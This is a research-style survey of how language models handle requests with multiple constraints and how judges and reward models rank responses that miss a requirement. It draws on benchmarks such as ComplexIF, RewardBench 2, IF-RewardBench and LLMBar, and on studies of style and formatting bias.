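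The formula can be tested on ComplexIF. Xu and colleagues built its format tasks by turning existing user requests into conversations with four to ten user turns and adding one, two or three IFBench constraints. The model being tested writes only the final response, which must satisfy every constraint given so far. To exclude impossible tasks, they kept a task only if the model that helped build it, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, could solve it within eight attempts.

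On average, the 14 models solved 33.5% of tasks with one constraint, 21.7% with two, and 13.7% with three. If each added constraint independently had a 33.5% chance of being met, the rates for two and three constraints would be only 11.2% and 3.8%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it treats 14 very different models as one. Xu and colleagues made the same calculation separately for each model, using its own one-constraint rate. Every model did better than predicted, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 with three.

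They attribute the difference to shared difficulty: in some tasks every constraint is hard to meet, so failures cluster. This raises the all-or-nothing score. In an invented example, half of the tasks are easy, and a model meets each constraint in them 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it meets each constraint 10% of the time. Overall, q is 50%, so the formula predicts that the model will complete 25% of the tasks with two constraints. It actually completes 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, which averages to 41%. The model misses the same number of constraints as the formula assumes, but more of the misses fall in tasks that it would have failed anyway.

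The size of the gap depends on how q is defined. If q is the share of constraints the model met in tasks of the same size, the published results for each model reproduce gaps close to 3.0 and 6.0 points. If q is the model's success rate on tasks with a single constraint, the gaps are about 8 points for both sizes. The two baselines differ because the models met 33.4% of constraints that came alone but 40.1% of those that came in pairs. This is probably due to the filter for solvable tasks, rather than a second constraint making the first one easier, since a task with two very hard constraints is less likely to be solved in eight attempts than a task with one.

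Clustering is stronger on the checklist tasks. Calculating from Xu and colleagues' results, if each model passed items independently at its own success rate, the models would complete about 26% of the 236 tasks with 10 to 14 items, on average. They completed 42%. Part of this gap could come from the judges, which graded all of a task's items together and may have been generous or strict with a whole response.

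Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the misses on the format tasks. Models met constraints given in the first turn as often as those given just before the final response, and conversation length made no measurable difference between four and ten turns. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is satisfying several constraints at once. They also cite a benchmark with 50-turn conversations in which accuracy fell over time, so these results may not hold for long conversations.

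### Up to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva tested the same question over a wider range. The benchmark draws on 36 types of constraint, from avoiding a word to making every sentence longer than the last, and puts 1 to 12 of them in each prompt for a short text. A separate program removes contradictory combinations, such as a required word that contains a forbidden letter. Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts, and code checked every constraint.

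The success rate per constraint fell slowly, by about 8% of its value with each addition:

average share of constraints met = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve within 0.2 percentage points on average. The share of requests completed in full fell much faster. With eight constraints, models met 40.7% of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, dropped below 50% full completion at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Each added constraint reduced compliance with structural requirements, such as exact numbers of words or sentences, about twice as much as compliance with requirements on particular words or letters.

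Vasileva's fit for complete success is close to an ordinary exponential, in which each added constraint removes about 31% of the remaining successes. A user who adds a sixth constraint should expect roughly the same proportional loss as with the third. The paper calls this collapse a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change such as water freezing, but the curve doesn't really have a point where it changes abruptly.

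Vasileva also measured whether constraints fail together, using the phi correlation, which is 0 when two constraints fail independently and 1 when they always pass or fail together. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067. The highest values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both an exact sentence count and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter.

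These results agree with ComplexIF on the main point. In both benchmarks, models miss constraints mostly independently, with a slight tendency for failures to come together, and the all-or-nothing score drops quickly as a result. A rough conversion puts the two on one scale. If a model meets each of two constraints with probability q, its chance of meeting both is

q² + phi × q × (1 − q)

With q at 40%, ComplexIF's gap of 3.0 points corresponds to a phi of about 0.13, which is higher than 0.067 but still small. Vasileva's paper also reports how far models exceeded a prediction based on independence, but that figure isn't comparable. It starts at 26 points for prompts with a single constraint, where it should be zero because there is nothing to combine. The prediction apparently used each constraint's success rate across prompts of all sizes, which is much lower than its success rate when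 it is the only constraint.

An experiment with retries supports the idea of shared difficulty. If a model completes a request with probability p and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 10%, at least one of five attempts would succeed 41% of the time. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt, they achieved only about two fifths of the improvement the formula predicts. The models wrote different text nearly every time but tended to fail on the same prompts.

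The two studies give different results on whether extra constraints make each one harder to meet. In Vasileva's benchmark, the share of constraints met fell from about 71% with one constraint to 29% with twelve. In ComplexIF's format tasks, it stayed between 33% and 40%. ComplexIF goes only up to three constraints, and its filter may have removed the hardest combinations, so it could easily miss a gradual decline. Part of the decline in Vasileva's benchmark has little to do with meeting several constraints at once, because some models refused long prompts and others ran out of space while still reasoning. With a larger output limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 88% of its success rate with each added constraint, up from 73%, and its completion rate first fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

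## How overall verdicts rank responses with missing parts

All the benchmark scores above start from a separate verdict on each requirement. A reward model, or a judge that picks the better of two emails, instead gives an overall verdict, weighing a missing requirement against tone, detail and everything else that makes a response attractive.

### How a pleasant tone can offset a missing requirement

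Suppose a reward model scores responses with the formula

r = a × tone + b × share of requirements met

where a and b are the weights on the two qualities. Let A, the friendly email without visit times, get 0.9 for tone, and let B, the complete but curt one, get 0.4. A meets 75% of the requirements and B meets all of them, so

r_A = 0.9a + 0.75b

r_B = 0.4a + b

B scores 0.25b higher than A on completeness and 0.5a lower on tone, so it wins only if b is more than 2a. If both weights are 1, A scores 1.65 and B scores 1.40, which gives a 56% chance that a labeler prefers A under the Bradley-Terry formula. A still wins if b is 1.5 times a, even though completeness then has more weight than tone.

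The threshold rises with the number of parts in the request. If the request had ten parts and A missed one, A would meet 90% of them, B's advantage would shrink to 0.1b, and b would have to exceed 5a. In general, when A misses one of n parts, B wins only if b exceeds n × a/2. An omission lowers the score less when the request has more parts, even though the landlord needs the visit times just as much.

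Averaging over the requirements causes this effect. If the reward model gave a fixed number of points for each requirement met, B would win whenever one requirement was worth more than a/2, however many requirements the request had. If the model gave credit for completeness only when every requirement was met, B would win whenever b was more than a/2.

Real reward models are not known to have this form. A reward model could heavily penalise missing visit times in an email about a repair and ignore a missing detail elsewhere. Researchers mostly have to infer what affects the score by testing which responses score higher.

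Some developers, however, build reward systems as explicit sums. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add a reward model's preference score, a factuality score and the share of hard constraints met, each with a weight of 1. Hard constraints are ones that a program can check, such as length or format. A language model extracts them from the request and writes a short Python program to check each one. Missing one of four hard constraints lowers the total by 0.25, and missing one of ten lowers it by 0.1. If two responses are equally factual, the incomplete one still wins when its preference score is higher by more than this deduction.

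### Which incomplete responses can be ranked

The formula shows when B would win, but not how much tone should count. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that it isn't clear in advance whether a poor response that satisfies a constraint is better than a good one that misses it. It is a judge benchmark, which tests a judge or reward model against trusted labels, so it needs pairs in which the right answer is not in dispute.

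The rule that Wen and colleagues use to compare two responses picks out such pairs. It is called Pareto dominance, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. With s_j again as the verdict on requirement j, B dominates A if

s_j(B) ≥ s_j(A) for every j, and s_j(B) > s_j(A) for at least one j

The table shows the rule applied to the four emails and the refusal. The verdicts are in checklist order: broken since Monday, repair date, visit times, length.

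| Response | Verdicts | Which responses it dominates |
|---|---|---|
| B, complete but curt | 1, 1, 1, 1 | A, C, D and the refusal |
| A, no visit times | 1, 1, 0, 1 | the refusal |
| C, too long | 1, 1, 1, 0 | none |
| D, no "since Monday" | 0, 1, 1, 1 | the refusal |
| Refusal | 0, 0, 0, 1 | none |

B dominates A because it also offers the visit times. If a judge still prefers A, it has either misjudged a requirement or credited something that isn't on the checklist.

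The rule can't rank A against C. It also can't rank C above the refusal, because the refusal is short enough, though a tenant would prefer C. Dominance therefore gives reliable labels for some pairs and none for others, including some that are easy to judge. A benchmark built on it can test whether a judge detects that a response does less, but not whether the judge weighs different failures sensibly.

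### Whether the score depends on the request

To mark A down, a reward model has to take the request into account. The same email would be complete if the tenant had never asked for visit times to be included. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested whether early reward models did this. Their test, Contrast Instructions, uses pairs of similar requests with different right answers. One request might ask what RAM stands for, and the other what ROM stands for. With R(request, response) as the score, they counted how often each of these held:

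response consistency: R(RAM question, RAM answer) > R(RAM question, ROM answer)

instruction consistency: R(RAM question, RAM answer) > R(ROM question, RAM answer)

The reward models were versions of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, trained on preferences about question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. They averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency; guessing would score 50% on both. Three of the researchers labelled 100 examples, and their majority vote scored 82.8% and 81.7%. Adding varied wording in training and averaging each score with those of similar training examples raised the reward models only to 57.3% and 54.1%.

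The result for instruction consistency is less damaging than it looks because Bradley-Terry training does not make scores comparable between requests. It uses only the difference in score between two responses to the same request. The low response consistency is more serious because the models were trained to rank two responses to the same request.

Newer reward models are much better at detecting an answer to the wrong question than at detecting a broken instruction. The Focus section of RewardBench 2 gives a reward model four responses, three of which are off-topic or answer a slightly different question. For example, a user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one of the wrong responses describes the environmental damage. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, gave the right response the highest score 98.4% of the time. When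 all four responses were on topic and three broke one precise instruction, the same model scored the right one highest only 66.3% of the time.

### Picking the one response that follows the instruction

That second figure comes from the Precise IF (instruction following) part of RewardBench 2. For each of its 160 prompts, Malik and colleagues added one constraint to a real user's question, then used programs to find one response that met the constraint and three that didn't, so guessing would score 25%. In one prompt, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The rejected responses explain the word correctly but leave some sentences without an emoji.

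All four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so they should be of similar quality apart from the constraint. Malik and colleagues also dropped constraints that tended to make answers worse, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, and checked every example by hand. Better writing in the responses that break the constraint is therefore unlikely to explain a low score.

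In their results from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54.4% and Claude Opus 4 41.9%. They reported the better of two prompts for each general language model. One prompt asked for the best of the four responses, and the other asked for a separate mark from 1 to 10 for each. With separate marks, judges often gave several responses the same number, so a response that broke the constraint could tie with the one that met it.

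Larger reward models had no advantage on this task. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same data from two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 44.4% and the 70-billion version 41.9%. On detecting factual errors, the larger one scored 81.3% and the smaller one 74.3%. A larger model presumably stores more facts, but checking whether a sentence ends in an emoji requires little factual knowledge.

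Two papers from 2026 have newer scores:

| Judge or reward model | Precise IF score | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | Wen and colleagues |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3% | Wen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.1% | Wen and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 64.4% | Wen and colleagues |
| GLM-4.6 | 51.3% | Wen and colleagues |
| Qwen3 32B | 38.1% | Wen and colleagues |

The other paper, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), shows how much the judge's instructions matter. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45.0% with no guidance and 56.7% when it first wrote a list of criteria for each prompt. It scored 76.1% with an "evaluation skill", a reusable guide on how to proceed and what to prioritise. The model could apparently check many of these constraints but didn't treat them as decisive without the guide.

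Part of that gain may be specific to the test. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the guide itself, with reasoning switched on, after seeing 100 of the 160 prompts with their right answers. In each of those prompts, the right answer was the response that met the added constraint. The scores come from the remaining 60 prompts, so one prompt is worth 1.7 percentage points. Weaker judges also gained less. Qwen3 8B, for example, rose from 30.0% to 42.8%.

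### Missing one requirement or several

RewardBench 2 adds a single constraint to each prompt. Peng and colleagues tested judges and reward models on requests with several constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that Pyatkin and colleagues made for testing models), has 444 pairs of responses written by GPT-4o. One response in each pair meets every constraint, and the other misses one, two or more.

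The table shows how often a selection of reward models and judges picked the complete response. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model or judge | Three or more missed (47 pairs) | Two missed (133 pairs) | One missed (264 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 78.7% | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
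| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| o3-mini | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% |

All five did worse when the incomplete response was closer to complete. With 264 pairs, random guessing would often score between 47% and 53%, and sometimes a few points outside that range, so INF-ORM's and GPT-4o's results on pairs with one missed constraint are hard to tell from guessing. A, C and D each miss one requirement, so they are the kind of incomplete response that was hardest to detect in this test.

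Some of the decline could come from labelling mistakes. GPT-4o also labelled the pairs, according to Wen and colleagues. If it wrongly marks one constraint as missed, a pair listed under "one missed" may have no real difference, while a pair listed under "three missed" still has two. Even so, a better method could tell many of these pairs apart. When Peng and colleagues added their checking programs, written by GPT-4o mini, to ArmoRM, accuracy on the pairs with one missed constraint rose from 59.5% to 78.0%. Over all 444 pairs, the full system scored 75.5%, and removing only the constraint checker cut this to 60.4%.

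The programs would help less with the landlord email. They could check C's length but not the visit times, because Peng and colleagues treat content as a soft constraint and leave it out of their checker. Newer judges also do better without such help. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.2% on the 444 pairs, GPT-5 mini 75.7%, and Skywork-Reward-V2 only 62.8%.

A third judge benchmark, PPE-IF, uses prompts from IFEval, a model benchmark whose constraints a program can check. It is part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a collection that Frick, Li and colleagues designed to predict how well a reward model would work in training without running the training (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024). According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the part of PPE with verifiable answers has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. PPE-IF covers 512 of those prompts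 and can test both pairwise choices and best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues warn that, because the prompts come from a well-known test, developers who use them to choose a reward model may in effect be tuning their models for that test.

In RewardBench 2 and Peng's benchmark, the model has to pick one best response, which meets every constraint. In reinforcement learning, all the responses to a difficult request may be incomplete, but the reward model still has to score the better ones higher. To test this, a benchmark must also rank incomplete responses against each other.

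### Ranking several incomplete responses

*IF-RewardBench*, which Wen and colleagues published in March 2026, is such a benchmark. It has 6,011 responses to 842 instructions, which have an average of 5.4 requirements each. Of the instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 include a system prompt.

To build it, Wen and colleagues had one of 16 models write eight responses to each instruction. Two annotators judged every response against every requirement, and a third person settled disagreements. For some instructions, existing programs checked the responses instead. The responses met 74.6% of the requirements. The team then formed a pair wherever one response dominated another, and two more annotators reviewed each pair. About 71% of the pairs passed, leaving 9,145, or about 11 per instruction.

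To measure how well a judge ranks the responses, Wen and colleagues use Kendall's correlation, written τ (tau). In its simplest form, for pairs with a known order,

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order)/(all pairs)

τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for guessing and −1 for an exactly reversed one. For the four landlord emails, dominance gives three known pairs, with B above A, C and D. A judge that ranks A first and B second gets two pairs right and one wrong, so its τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. *IF-RewardBench* uses a version that also adjusts for ties.

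Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges and reward models. With a checklist, the share of requirements met determines the ranking. Without one, general language models compare the responses in pairs, and reward models score each response. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge or reward model | τ with a checklist | τ without a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | not tested |
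| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | not possible | 0.133 |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model from RewardBench 2 | not possible | 0.124 |
| RRM-32B, a reward model that reasons before it answers | not tested | 0.072 |

With a checklist, Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, scored 0.609 and people scored 0.755. The best dedicated reward model scored 0.133 without one. If there were no ties, these scores would mean that about 80%, 88% and 57% of pairs were in the right order. The checklist means that people's score isn't directly comparable with the reward models', but Gemini 3 Flash did the same task as the reward models and scored 0.513.

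Tone can't easily explain the low scores, because all the responses to an instruction come from one model and the annotators removed pairs that differed clearly in style, format or writing quality. Length doesn't explain them either, since the better responses averaged 1,276 characters and the worse ones 1,248, and the better response was longer in 49% of pairs.

In the formula at the start of this section, when two responses have equal tone, the more complete one wins for any positive b. If reward models do only slightly better than chance on such pairs, they must therefore give the missing requirement very little weight, or differences too small for the annotators to notice must outweigh it. The same Skywork model scored 88% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues' judge benchmark, so doing well on one instruction-following test doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

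Because of this filtering, *IF-RewardBench* can't measure how often a judge would choose A over B. But a reward model that has trouble detecting a missing requirement when nothing else differs is unlikely to detect one when the incomplete response also opens with a warm greeting.

### Finding the unmet requirements

The checklist results also show which mistakes the judges make. Wen and colleagues report separate F1 scores for requirements that the response met and those it didn't. For unmet requirements, precision is the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of truly unmet requirements that the judge finds. F1 combines the two:

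F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

| Judge | F1 on met requirements | F1 on unmet requirements |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.840 | 0.251 |

Even a judge that marked every requirement as met would score high on the met requirements. About 75% of the requirements were met, so its precision would be 0.746 and its recall 1, for an F1 of about 0.85. Llama 3.3 70B does no better than that, though the comparison is approximate because Wen and colleagues compute F1 for each example and then average. The judges clearly differ much more in how well they find unmet requirements, which are also what separate an incomplete response from a complete one.

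People score only 0.744 on unmet requirements, so some of the verdicts must be debatable. Judges came closest to people on requirements about numbers and formats, and did worst on those about style or playing a role in a particular situation. Ranking was also harder when the instruction had more requirements or a stronger model wrote the responses. Judging responses will probably get harder as models improve and leave out less.

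Reasoning before answering helps more when the judge has a checklist. When Wen and colleagues turned reasoning off, GLM-4.6's score fell from 0.422 to 0.284 with a checklist, but only from 0.270 to 0.253 without one. Taking the majority of seven verdicts raised its score to 0.484 with a checklist and 0.304 without one. Extra computation therefore improved the overall verdicts somewhat, but they still scored below the 0.422 that the model reached with a checklist and a single attempt.

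### When a checklist improves the ranking

On average, every general model tested with and without a checklist ranked responses better with one. The gap was 0.06 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.15 for GLM-4.6. Wen and colleagues suggest that without a checklist, judges struggle to pick out the requirements in a complicated instruction. The results for the three kinds of instruction support this, at least for the stronger judges. Each cell gives τ with a checklist, then without one.

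| Judge | Single request | Longer conversation | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561, 0.589 | 0.599, 0.460 | 0.555, 0.489 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.523, 0.521 | 0.510, 0.438 | 0.523, 0.410 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.359, 0.397 | 0.412, 0.257 | 0.415, 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429, 0.359 | 0.428, 0.263 | 0.409, 0.189 |

For single requests, the checklist made no difference to GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly better without it. The landlord request is a single request, with all four requirements in one short message. The checklist helped much more when some requirements came from earlier in the conversation or from a system prompt.

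Part of the gap for system prompts comes from conflicting instructions. In one example, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The benchmark treats the system prompt's rules as the valid ones, but GPT-5 mini chose the response that followed the user's. A judge with a checklist doesn't have to decide which rules apply, because the checklist contains only the rules from the system prompt.

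About 50 of the 247 instructions with a system prompt come from a source where such conflicts are frequent, and most judges did worse than guessing on them. GLM-4.6 had a τ of −0.568 on these instructions, and Skywork-Reward-V2 had −0.489. These judges may have detected every requirement but given priority to the wrong person. If all 247 instructions count equally, leaving out these 50 would raise GLM-4.6's score without a checklist from 0.19 to about 0.38, close to its 0.41 with a checklist. Skywork's average over the three kinds of instruction would rise only from 0.13 to about 0.18, so conflicting instructions don't explain why reward models do badly.

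A better ranking also doesn't guarantee a better choice of response. Wen and colleagues collected 300 new instructions from users of a chat service, had a model write eight responses to each, and let 15 judges and reward models select the best. They then used human annotations to measure the share of requirements that the selected responses met. GPT-5 mini's choices met 83.8% when it used a checklist and 85.7% when it didn't. Eight of the 12 general models chose slightly better responses without a checklist. The best reward model's choices met 81.7%.

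Ties probably explain some of this. A checklist with four requirements allows only five scores, so several of the eight responses can tie for first place. When that happened, Wen and colleagues used the average quality of the tied responses. Pairwise comparisons usually leave fewer ties, so a developer could use the checklist to find the most complete responses and then a comparison to choose among them. For the landlord email, that method would select B, and tone would matter only if another email also met all four requirements.

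## Why good tone and presentation can outweigh a missing part

Suppose someone rewrites response A in the blunt style of B, still without the visit times: "The boiler has been broken since Monday. Tell me the date it will be repaired." The friendly and blunt versions omit the same requirement. If the friendly one beats B more often, tone must be the reason. Good tone therefore helps an incomplete response if this difference is positive:

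effect of tone = P(friendly A beats B) − P(blunt A beats B)

In the simple formula above, with both weights at 1, the blunt version of A scores 1.15 and B scores 1.40, so blunt A has a 44% chance of winning. The friendly version of A has a 56% chance. The friendly tone therefore adds 12 percentage points, which is enough to make A the likely winner in this example.

A warm tone could outweigh a missing part in two ways. The judge might detect the gap but give the tone more weight, or the tone might make it miss the gap. A developer can address the first problem by telling the judge to prioritize following instructions over tone. That is less likely to help when the judge has wrongly concluded that the response followed the instructions.

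### Polished answers to a different request

LLMBar, a judge benchmark that Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, tests whether judges prefer a polished response to one that does what the user asked. Of its 419 pairs of responses, 100 come from existing preference data, after the team removed or edited pairs without a clear winner. The team built the other 319, the adversarial set, so that the wrong response often had a better tone, a better format or more detail.

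| Adversarial subset | Pairs | Source of the wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | a stronger model's or a person's answer to a similar request |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar request that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, asked for an unhelpful response that looks right |
| Manual | 46 | the researchers |

In one Neighbor pair, the user asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right response is just "96". The wrong one explains the general formula in full sentences and never calculates the answer.

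To make the set harder, the team then had four judges built on ChatGPT compare each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. In a sample of 60 adversarial pairs, two experts agreed on 57 (95%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Judge or reward model | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
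|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| PaLM 2, plain prompt | 82.0% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, plain prompt | 77.0% | 32.6% |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0% | 32.0% |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, human labels | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, machine labels | 68.0% | 31.1% |
| SteamSHP, a small preference model | 63.5% | 31.1% |

A judge that chose at random would score about 50%. The two reward models and SteamSHP scored 31% to 38%, so some feature of the wrong responses led them to prefer those responses. ChatGPT's score is low partly because the filter removed pairs that ChatGPT judged correctly. The filter didn't use judgments from Llama 2 or the reward models, but it would have lowered their scores too if they share ChatGPT's weaknesses.

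LLMBar only partly tests omissions. In the Neighbor and GPTInst subsets, which make up 71% of the adversarial pairs, the wrong response answers a different request. In the tenant example, that would be a charming email about a dripping tap. One pair from the Manual subset is closer to response A. The user asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017, and the right response says in one sentence that there was an independence referendum. The wrong response is a paragraph about the region's location, language, economy and independence movement that doesn't mention the referendum.

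The scores from 2023 are also out of date. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on the same adversarial pairs. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 88.6%, GPT-4o 84.5%, and the reward model Nemotron-4-340B 84.6%. The experts agreed on 95% of the pairs, which leaves little room to tell the strongest judges apart.

### Well-written responses that break one requirement

A smaller test in the appendix of the LLMBar paper is more relevant to partial compliance. Zeng and colleagues started with ordinary requests, each paired with a small model's response and a reference response. A program then searched for a rule that the small model's response happened to meet and the reference response broke, such as avoiding the letter "f", including the word "order", or using exactly 23 words. The researchers added the rule to the request and said it took priority, even at the expense of quality.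 This produced 89 pairs in which the reference response is clearly the wrong choice, even though it is usually better written.

With the same prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly 46.6% of the time, Llama 2 70B 21.3%, and PaLM 2 19.1%. GPT-4's best prompt raised its score only to 55.6%. With so few pairs, neither GPT-4 score is clearly different from guessing. The team didn't filter these pairs against ChatGPT, so the filter can't explain the low scores.

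The models of 2023 were bad at counting words and finding letters, though. Suppose a judge detects the broken rule in a share d of the pairs and always decides those correctly. In the rest, it picks the better-written response with probability w. Then

accuracy = d + (1 − d) × (1 − w)

A judge that notices the broken rule in 11% of cases, and picks the better-written response in 90% of the rest, scores about 20%. A judge that notices every broken rule but bases its verdict on the rule in only one case in five would also score 20%. The scores therefore suggest that writing quality decided most of the verdicts, but they don't show whether the judge missed the broken rules or noticed them and usually chose the better-written response anyway.

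Only about 15 of the 89 pairs are clear omissions, where a required word or letter is missing. Most of the others involve a count, a position or a ban. A missing visit time should be easier to detect than a wrong seventeenth word, so these scores probably exaggerate how often a judge would choose A.

### Prompts that make judges more or less vulnerable

GPT-4 made some of its errors on LLMBar because it had the wrong priorities. When Zeng and colleagues told it to consider first whether a response carried out the instruction, and only then the response's helpfulness or level of detail, GPT-4's score on the adversarial pairs rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. The added rules also said that a response should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for. The rules gave GPT-4 no new information about the pairs, so it must already have been able to recognise many of the wrong responses.

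Asking GPT-4 to explain its choice before giving it, with the same rules in place, lowered its score to 76.6%. PaLM 2's score fell from 65.2% to 55.1%. The researchers reported that the explanations were often even more biased towards the polished response. This is probably because it's easy to write a sentence praising a response's detail or tone, and the verdict then has to fit the explanation.

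In another of their experiments, each request asked for a deliberately unhelpful response, so the unhelpful one was the right choice. An early version of ChatGPT scored 84.7% when it answered directly and 29.7% when it reasoned first. Its explanations often gave accurate reasons for preferring the helpful response but ignored the part of the request that asked for an unhelpful one.

Reasoning doesn't always hurt. Liu and colleagues tried 15 prompting methods on 25 open models, and asking for an explanation made almost no difference to the average score on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. In their comparison of individual models, o1-mini scored highest, and OpenAI trained it to reason before answering. The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods on those pairs and on MT-Bench, where experts judged ordinary chatbot conversations.

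| What the judge does before its verdict | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses each response separately | 61.8% | 69.7% |
| Writes criteria for the request and its own answer | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Explains its choice | 53.6% | 70.2% |
| Nothing (short prompt with rules) | 53.5% | 70.7% |
| Compares several aspects of quality, one at a time | 42.3% | 72.5% |

The averages are low because many of the 25 models are small. Still, judges did better on the adversarial pairs when they first worked out what a good answer to the specific request would contain. Comparing aspects of quality one by one gave the best result on ordinary conversations but scored below chance on the adversarial pairs. The wrong responses in LLMBar have qualities that such a comparison is likely to reward, such as detail and clarity.

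The best method also depends on the model. Analysing each response separately worked best for the ten weakest models, while the ten strongest did better with criteria and a reference answer. The weaker models generally gained more. Using the best method for each model raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the adversarial pairs by 18.5 points, but Llama 3.1 405B's by only 4.7.

GPT-4o judged the adversarial pairs less accurately with prompts from two popular chatbot benchmarks than with the short prompt. It scored 84.5% with the short prompt, 78.8% with Arena-Hard's prompt and 70.2% with AlpacaEval's. But on MT-Bench, it scored three to four points higher with the benchmark prompts than with the short one. A developer who picked a prompt because the judge's choices matched people's on ordinary conversations could therefore end up with a judge that is easier to mislead.

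### Changing only the tone or format

LLMBar changes content and presentation together. To isolate presentation, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses containing a feature such as bold text and paired each with a copy that had only that feature removed. They made 200 pairs for each feature. A judge with no preference would choose the version with the feature half the time. The affirmative opening in the table is a phrase like "Sure, here are five countries".

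| Judge or reward model | Bold text | Affirmative opening | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 88.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B, a judge | 99.3% | 85.0% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX 8B, a reward model | 95.5% | 59.5% | 28.5% |
| ArmoRM 8B, a reward model | 98.0% | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| OffsetBias 8B, a reward model | 77.5% | 30.5% | 38.0% |

The two judges and three reward models all preferred bold text. The judges also preferred affirmative openings and exclamation marks, but all three reward models preferred responses without exclamation marks, and two preferred responses without affirmative openings. A friendly manner can therefore raise the score from one model and lower it from another. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to reduce other biases, preferred lists more strongly than FsfairX did (84% versus 68.5%).

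These percentages show which response a model prefers, not how strongly. When two responses are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold text can decide every pair. So ArmoRM's 98% doesn't mean it would score a bold email without visit times above a plain one that includes them.

Zhang and colleagues also give two examples in which formatting did reverse a ranking. In one example, both responses correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one until the researchers put parts of the other in bold. This resembles the comparison between friendly and blunt A, because only the presentation of the losing response changed. But both responses answered the question, and two examples can't show how often such reversals happen.

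A reward model can learn a strong preference for a format from very little data. In another experiment, the researchers removed every response with bold text from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose bold versions 57.5% of the time. When they added pairs favouring bold text, equal to 0.7% of the dataset, the figure rose to 88%.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the effects of larger changes to the text. They applied each change to all of one model's responses to the Arena-Hard questions and had GPT-4o mini judge the results against the usual baseline responses. For three of the changes, another model rewrote the text with instructions to keep every factual claim. For the fourth, the researchers changed one important fact in each response by hand.

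| Change to the responses | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text as short as possible | 63% |
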